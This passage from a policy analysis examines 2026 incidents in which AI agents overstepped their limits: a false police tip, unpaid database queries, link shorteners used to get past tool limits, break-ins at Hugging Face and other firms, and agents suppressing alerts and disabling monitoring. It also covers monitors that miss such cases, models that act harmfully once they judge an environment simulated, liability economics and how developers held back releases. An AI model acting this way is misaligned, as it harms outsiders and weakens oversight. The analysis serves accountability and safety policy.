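- *Submitting sensitive forms.* Besides the police tip, agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, none of which it processed, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.
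- *Getting data without permission or payment.* During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.
- *Avoiding limits on a tool.* Agents used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for them.

In the police case, Anthropic had told Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, Claude claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

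Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but a police officer reading the tip could not have known that. Anthropic noticed the tip after 72 days and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact, yet it responded with a broader restriction. This makes sense if the main problem was that the company had trouble noticing such cases. The September search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it was meant to find incidents as serious as the break-ins. Submitting a false form looks like normal web use, so a monitor built to detect hacking may miss it.

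Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the described cases in its own tests. Those tests are useful, but they show only that the tools catch known failures. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that examines AI systems, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification. An outside tester could try the tools on failures their designers had not seen.

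### Why the products stayed online

The October decision left Anthropic's products connected, so customers could still use Claude to search the web and operate a browser. In August, Anthropic had made a similar exception to its new testing rules for customers using models with normal safeguards.

For the hacking incidents, there are good reasons to treat tests and products differently. In the tests, Claude was told to attack something, the usual safeguards were absent, and the exercise was repeated thousands of times. Ordinary product use, such as planning a holiday, involves none of these conditions. Anthropic calculated that the safeguards in Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the automated approval in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

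The October cases weaken this distinction. Claude was doing a scientific analysis, a statistics project and simple web page tasks, all of which customers might ask for. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Claude could meet obstacles in customers' tasks too. A Ukrainian report by Sizov (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, notes that Anthropic does not think its alignment training is sufficient yet for search and computer use, and that these skills are central to the agents it sells.

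Developers could still be consistent in isolating tests while connecting products. If both carry the same risk per task, it is reasonable to disconnect the one that benefits less from being online. Many tests work nearly as well with stored pages, but an agent that books trains needs a live connection. A customer may also be watching the product and can refuse a bad action, though the evidence on approval prompts suggests that many would not.

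But Anthropic's stated condition was about monitoring, not benefits. If the company could not yet confirm that it would catch a false form in its own tests, it needed another reason to think it would catch one in a customer's session. Product safeguards might provide that reason, and Anthropic could show that they do by publishing how often they stop each of the four behaviours during ordinary work, including in cases their designers have not seen.

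Without such figures, the decision is easier to explain by what Anthropic would lose from disconnecting systems than by risk. Disconnecting tests makes them somewhat less realistic, while disconnecting products would remove a feature that customers pay for and that rivals would still offer.

The decision also fits poorly with the argument that developers learn about risk by connecting systems. Live access should teach a developer the most in its own tests, where it can choose the task, record everything and stop a run. Anthropic removed live access there but kept it in products, where the company has less control. If similar failures happen in products, customers and outsiders will discover them.

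### Copies of the web

Developers could get some of the realism without the danger by testing agents on simulated websites and services. In the case of the police tip, a copy of the page with a form that sends nothing would have revealed the same behaviour without sending a false report to a police department.

The work required depends on what the test has to include. Copying a few pages and forms takes little effort. A mock company with logins, databases and staff who answer email takes far more, and someone has to update it as real software changes. Developers can instead have a second model write the response to each action. Anthropic did this in August when it tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat, and the model attacked simulated companies. This method avoids building each website by hand, but it uses more computing power, and the second model may simulate a server that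 behaves unlike any real one.

Copies also contain only what their builders thought to include. Before July, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built one after the incidents showed the need for it. The surprise came from the live internet, and Anthropic could then study it repeatedly in the copy. This is the best argument for some live testing, though it doesn't justify live testing without close monitoring.

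A more basic problem is that models may behave differently when they think their environment is simulated. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet. A more convincing replica would help with this test but might make models more likely to mistake real systems for replicas. If 99 out of 100 realistic environments that a model encounters are replicas, a model that always assumes it is in one will be right 99% of the time and may attack real systems in the remaining 1%.

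Developers can reduce this problem by training models to respect the same limits whether or not they think their surroundings are real. For questions a copy can't answer, developers could use live systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and block connections to everything else. Such a test would offer the agent fewer targets than the open internet and take longer to arrange. But the owners would know to watch for the agent, and other organisations would not be left to detect a test they hadn't agreed to.

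## Who pays when a connected system does harm

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI said that the July attack affected no customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, and did not interrupt its services. But Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

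An external cost is harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customer. If a user turns off the sandbox and the agent deletes the user's own files, the loss falls on someone who chose the risk and benefited from the agent. But when an agent deletes a database of other people's medical appointments, the loss is shared by people who got no benefit from it. Precautions can be an external cost too, since a company that pays someone to check its servers for stray agents has spent the money even if the search finds nothing.

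### Adding outsiders to the two-firm example

In the growing market described earlier, two firms earn $50 million each if both restrict their agents and $60 million each if both connect them. Suppose each connected firm also causes outsiders an expected loss of $35 million through stolen data, repairs and wasted staff time. If both firms connect, they gain $20 million between them, while outsiders lose an expected $70 million.

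A law could make each connected firm pay for the 35:

| What the firms do | Earnings with no charge | Earnings with a charge of 35 | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| One connects, one restricts | 80 and 30 | 45 and 30 | 35 |
| Both connect | 60 each | 25 each | 70 |

A firm now earns more by restricting than by connecting, whatever its rival does. It earns 50 instead of 45 if the rival restricts, and 30 instead of 25 if the rival connects. Each firm therefore has reason to restrict without a promise that its rival will do the same.

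A smaller charge might change nothing. Connecting is worth 30 to each firm in both cases, so both would stay connected if the charge were 25. The charge affects the firms the same way whether the money goes to the victims or to the government, but the victims are compensated only if it goes to them.

### What users gain

These figures leave out users, who may value a connected agent at more than they pay for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent that saves $50 worth of time is $30 better off, and that $30 doesn't appear in the developer's earnings. When both firms connect, firms and outsiders together lose 50, so connection is better for society if users gain more than 50.

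Full liability, which makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes, could prevent that. Suppose users gain 60. Society would be 10 better off with connected agents, but each firm would be charged 35 for connecting its agents, which is worth only 30 to it, so both restrict them. They would connect them if each could collect just over 5 more from its users. Competition makes this difficult, because a firm that raises its price may lose users to its rival.

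Liability can also fail to prevent a connection that does more harm than good. If each firm collects 6 more from its users, connecting is worth 36 and both firms connect. They would connect even if users gained only 40 in total and society ended up 10 worse off, because part of a firm's gain comes from taking customers from its rival, which adds nothing to the total.

Unlike a ban, a charge rewards a firm for making its connection safer. If a better sandbox cut the harm to outsiders from 35 to 25 per firm, the charge would fall with it and connecting would be profitable again, so each firm would spend up to 5 on the sandbox. Without a charge, outsiders would get all the benefit, and a firm that cared only about its earnings would spend nothing.

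### California's case against OpenAI

Courts can impose such a charge after the harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

The argument rests on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to Bonta, it also knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, yet it removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

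OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless. It doesn't help the company argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory had identified.

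Bonta's theory could discourage openness, because companies may publish fewer warnings if courts use them as evidence that the company foresaw an accident. Bonta already cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of telling investigators too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

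The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants OpenAI's foundation and its company to each pay $2,500 for every proven violation of the business law. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. That is trivial for a business preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). A court could count far more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled.

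The other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI. Bonta wants orders that would change how the company works, and he wants it to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to trace, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test with no customers. Bonta also asks for restitution, which returns money that a defendant obtained improperly. That would help misled customers more than outsiders such as Hugging Face, so the outsiders might still have to bring their own claims even if California wins completely.

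Bonta argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, but sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most cheaply. According to Nolan, in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude got into systems through basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Criminals could have used the same weaknesses. If developers paid for every loss, the systems' owners would have less reason to fix them. This applies less to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

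Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states demanded more transparency from the company. These actions concern agents that should have been isolated. A ruling against OpenAI would settle less about an agent that a customer connects on purpose, because OpenAI could point to the customer's choice.

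### Who has to be told

People can't sue over a break-in they never hear about. Requirements to report incidents give victims and regulators a chance to act, although they don't make anyone pay for the harm.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Next Web reports that these developers must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. The Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

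OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act doesn't clearly specify how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

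In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office's enforcement unit is small, with about 36 people.

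In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As passed in 2025, the law makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack caused neither.

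SB 53 also does little to make developers pay. Legislators dropped liability provisions to get it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It describes the federal government as still working through similar questions.

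Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note. Unlike an incident report, an audit can find a missing precaution before anyone is harmed. But these laws all target the developers of the most powerful models, so they offer little to someone harmed by a local shop's badly configured agent.

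### Terms, warnings and people who signed nothing

Software companies commonly sell their products without guarantees and limit what customers can claim. Product warnings have a similar effect. For example, OpenAI labels Codex's full access mode "not recommended", so if a user turns it on and loses files, the company can say it advised against using that mode.

Terms and warnings can move a loss from the developer to its customer, but they can't bind anyone else. Suppose the online shop with the wrong delivery dates gives its agent full access, and the agent leaks customers' addresses. The shop's contract with the developer affects whether the shop can recover any money, but the shop's customers never signed it. They can claim against the shop or try to claim against the developer. If the shop goes bankrupt and the claim against the developer fails, they bear the loss themselves.

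It makes sense for the shop to pay if it ignored good advice and an allowlist would have prevented the leak. It makes less sense if the leak was caused by a fault in the model that only the developer could have found and fixed. If the shop pays anyway, the developer has little financial reason to fix faults that harm other people.

Warnings can also count against a developer. The word "dangerously" in a command shows that its maker foresaw danger, and Bonta uses OpenAI's public statements in the same way. Altman has said that he resolved not to give Codex full access, then gave it within two hours, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it expected warnings to stop people.

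Deciding who is responsible is even harder when several companies run a system together. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic supplied the model and the false statement that it had no internet access, while Irregular supplied the misconfigured environment. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, asked who is "ultimately responsible" when an agent acts outside its limits. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular could divide the costs, but a victim would still have to work out whom to sue.

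### What insurers cover

Ordinary business insurance used to pay for many AI losses because nothing in the policies excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business harms someone else. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including systems that produce text or code, so it could apply to much of what agents do.

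Two narrower versions exclude only certain losses, such as harm from a company's finished products. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the problem, but the filings McMullin describes are consistent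 with her view.

Policies that specifically cover cyberattacks are less restrictive. Insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most of these policies are written for security breaches. If a company lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses and the agent exposes private data, the insurer might refuse to pay because there was no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. A few insurers sell separate cover for particular AI failures, such as a model inventing facts.

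Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and because one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, would pay about $10 million every year if the losses were independent. If the losses could only happen all at once, through a single faulty update, it would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average yearly payout is the same in both cases, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

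Good insurance would compensate victims and also charge companies in advance for the risk they impose on outsiders. If outsiders' expected losses were $2,000 a year from a company that uses full access mode and $200 from one that uses a sandbox, an insurer could charge the first company $1,800 more. A policy that excludes these losses removes that charge, and may leave victims with a claim against a business that can't pay.

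### Whether reputation is penalty enough

A developer could argue that legal penalties are unnecessary because customers and investors will abandon a company whose agents hack strangers. Nolan thought the incidents could threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings. In August, before any court had ordered it to change, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. But state attorneys general had already written to the company, so fear of legal action may have influenced the decision as much as concern for its reputation.

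There is less sign that customers punished the companies. In December 2026 OpenAI offered its always-on agents to Plus subscribers worldwide, so it evidently expected many people to trust it with their accounts less than five months after the attack. Revenue alone can't settle the question, because in a fast-growing market a company can lose customers over an incident and still report higher sales. A better test would compare how many customers each developer lost in the weeks before and after its disclosure, and also count business customers who reduced their agents' access without cancelling.

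Customers also have little reason to leave over harm to other people, because it doesn't make the product worse for them, as deleting their own files would. An agent that copied a stranger's dataset can still book restaurants as well as before. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all had similar incidents, so a customer who left OpenAI on principle had few alternatives. Companies can even protect their reputations by not reporting incidents, since a company that reports 27 looks worse than one that reports none.

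### Victims who never noticed

Courts and customers cannot respond to harm that nobody discovers. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing, according to Nolan.

Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how undiscovered harm weakens liability. If only one victim in four could make a claim, the expected charge in the two-firm example would fall from 35 to about 9, and both firms would connect again. To restore the full charge, courts would have to make firms pay four times the harm in each discovered case. Nobody knows the right multiple. "We don't really know the scale of the problem," said Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

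Even known harm can be hard to price. Hugging Face can add up the hours its staff spent on repairs, but the harm from the five datasets depends on what they contained and who has copies. The benefit to users is just as uncertain, so no one can calculate whether connected agents have so far done society more good than harm.

Developers are in the best position to find hidden victims because they have transcripts of what their agents did. But liability gives them a reason not to look, since each victim they find may become a claimant. Charnock and colleagues see a similar problem with giving independent assessors employee-level access, because developers may fear that the assessors will find something that creates legal trouble. A law could reduce this conflict by making developers pay less for harm they find and report promptly than for harm someone else discovers.

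## When developers do hold back

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back systems before any court told them to. They delayed models, offered them to fewer people and stopped some training. A company that considered only usefulness and competition would sell a better model to everyone at once, so these cases help show how strong those pressures are.

### The model Anthropic didn't sell to the public

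On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview needed almost no human help to find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

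Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It called this programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI had acted out of general caution because it didn't know what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic feared a specific harm. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

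Anthropic still let its own staff use the model. They had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic acknowledged in a separate risk report that by April they were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other agent work. The company gave up sales but kept the productivity it gains from giving agents broad internal access.

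Anthropic soon wanted to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were concerned about security. They also worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power, which they believed was scarcer there than at its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

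### What changed before Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards. It gave Glasswing partners a version called Claude Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

The underlying model was no less dangerous, but Anthropic had built new classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

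Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Users got the model sooner, but it refused some harmless requests. Users were angrier about another limit, which made Fable 5 worse at AI research without telling them. Anthropic quickly changed that limit so that users were told when it applied, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch.

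Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

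### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.3-Codex for similar reasons in February. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a model with that rating is released (Goldman, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, 2026).

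OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex for paying ChatGPT users on 5 February, but sent some risky requests to an older model and let security professionals apply for fuller access. It also held the model back from its API, which lets other companies' software run a model automatically and on a large scale. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the API release to 24 February, 19 days after the launch.

That delay is weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI had also released the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to paying ChatGPT users first and planned to add it to the API in the following weeks, even though that model did not have a High rating. The company may have staggered the later launch out of habit.

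OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools, then restored a more limited way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

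OpenAI's pause of work on Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the attack, overlapped with these measures but had a different cause. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent tests could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, the level above High. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limits on network and tool access.

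On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the new safeguards were good enough for release. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

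### Pauses inside Anthropic

After its own incidents came to light in July, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a monitor that could block a model's attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, though some was still waiting for review.

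Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic says this effort began in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes it alongside the pauses. The company had concluded that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and that its older controls were no longer adequate for its internal agents. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

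In April Anthropic also froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or tasks a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

The April work is better evidence of discretion than the August pauses, because no public scandal had forced Anthropic to act. But better security also protects the company's own secrets, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

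### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Mythos Preview | Astra | Anthropic's summer pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Help with cyberattacks | Attacks on almost any major software | Attacks on well-protected systems, by users or by the model itself | Models breaking into real systems during tests or training |
| Revenue forgone | Unknown; some API sales | Unknown; sales to the general public | Unknown; some weeks of sales | Unknown; no product withdrawn |
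| Length of delay | 19 days, for the API only | 63 days, until Fable 5 | 27 days from the August warning to release | Several weeks, longer for some training |
| Did rivals have an equivalent? | Probably close; OpenAI claimed a lead in coding | None publicly known | Probably; Anthropic already sold Fable 5 | OpenAI had similar models and similar problems |
| Did a government intervene? | No known intervention | Yes; the White House opposed wider access | No known order; OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily | No known order |

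The delays did not always grow in proportion to the danger. OpenAI gave Astra a higher risk rating than GPT-5.3-Codex but took only about a week longer to release it. By then, OpenAI had improved its safeguards over several launches, and Anthropic was selling a strong competitor. Either could explain the speed equally well.

The longest delay came when the developer seemed furthest ahead. Anthropic knew of no rival selling anything like Mythos Preview in April, though it expected others to catch up soon. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a team with a large lead can be more careful.

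None of the companies has published how much it lost by holding back, and the loss depends on how much spare computing power the company had. If a company's computers are fully occupied and earn $100 million a week running its current model, and a new model would earn $130 million a week on the same machines, withholding the new model for nine weeks loses the company $270 million, not the full $1.17 billion the new model would have brought in. If the company had idle machines, it could have sold both models, and the loss would be much larger.

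Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power in the spring. But in June it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had "sufficient capacity". If capacity was also tight in April, Anthropic gave up less by withholding Mythos Preview than the model's abilities suggest.

While OpenAI held back Astra, it still had an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sell. On 21 August it cut Sol's price by 20% for input and 33% for output, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It gave no reason, but the lower price may have helped it avoid losing customers to rivals.

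### Who may use a model and what it may reach

A developer can limit who uses a model, for example by selling it only to approved security teams. It can also limit what the model can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox with no network. A developer can use either limit without the other. Glasswing partners could give Mythos Preview a command line on their own systems, while ordinary customers on some paid ChatGPT plans could use the first cloud version of Codex, which had no internet access during tasks.

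Both developers mainly limited who could use the products compared here. Anthropic chose partners for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI checked who was asking for its models' strongest hacking skills, an approach described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). For everyone else, they limited which requests the model would answer. OpenAI warns in its documentation that approval under this programme does not configure a customer's tools or environment, so customers have to set limits on files and networks separately.

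The developers restricted internet access mainly in their own research. OpenAI isolated its riskier jobs from the internet, and Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In October Anthropic also disconnected its internal tests from the live internet.

Choosing users carefully makes sense if the main danger is that someone will ask for an exploit. A sandbox wouldn't help much against that danger, because a criminal could copy the code out and run it elsewhere. But vetting users does little about a model that exceeds its authorisation without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, and Mythos 5 still took unauthorised action against real targets during the institute's test.

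OpenAI identified both dangers in Astra. For customers, it addressed the second with training and with monitors that can stop a task, but it did not remove internet access. Astra could operate browsers and desktops at launch, and by the end of September OpenAI was also offering developers a hosted browser for their agents.

Anthropic refused to sell Mythos Preview to most people while its own staff used the model as an agent. The refusal is evidence against the idea that competition forces every release. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would disconnect a useful system from the internet.

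### Real discretion or a cheap delay

These cases can support the view that developers have a real choice. Anthropic kept its best model from ordinary customers for two months although its own policy would have allowed a release, and OpenAI delayed Astra even though a rival was already selling a powerful model. Both companies remained among the leaders. A developer that claims competition leaves no room for even a few weeks of caution has to explain why these delays were possible.

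A more sceptical reading is that the companies held back only when they had little to lose. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". They kept selling their other models, and they could also sell restricted access. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as customers later paid for Fable 5. OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to look careful after July, although it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face attack.

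A short delay can still be meaningful. If a safeguard takes nine weeks to build, waiting nine weeks is enough, and Fable 5 did have protections that Mythos Preview lacked in April. The harder case would be a safeguard that took a year to build while a rival sold an equally capable model without it. Neither company faced that choice in 2026. The closest case was Astra, whose delay lasted weeks.

The two readings are therefore compatible. Developers had enough freedom to delay a release by a month or two, especially when they were ahead, but nobody has seen how they would handle a long and expensive delay. OpenAI or Anthropic also had a fairly cheap option that went unused, which was to offer its new model without live internet access for the first few weeks, as OpenAI did with Codex in 2025. That would have done little to stop a determined criminal, but it would have limited what the model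 could do by mistake while the company watched how it behaved with real customers.
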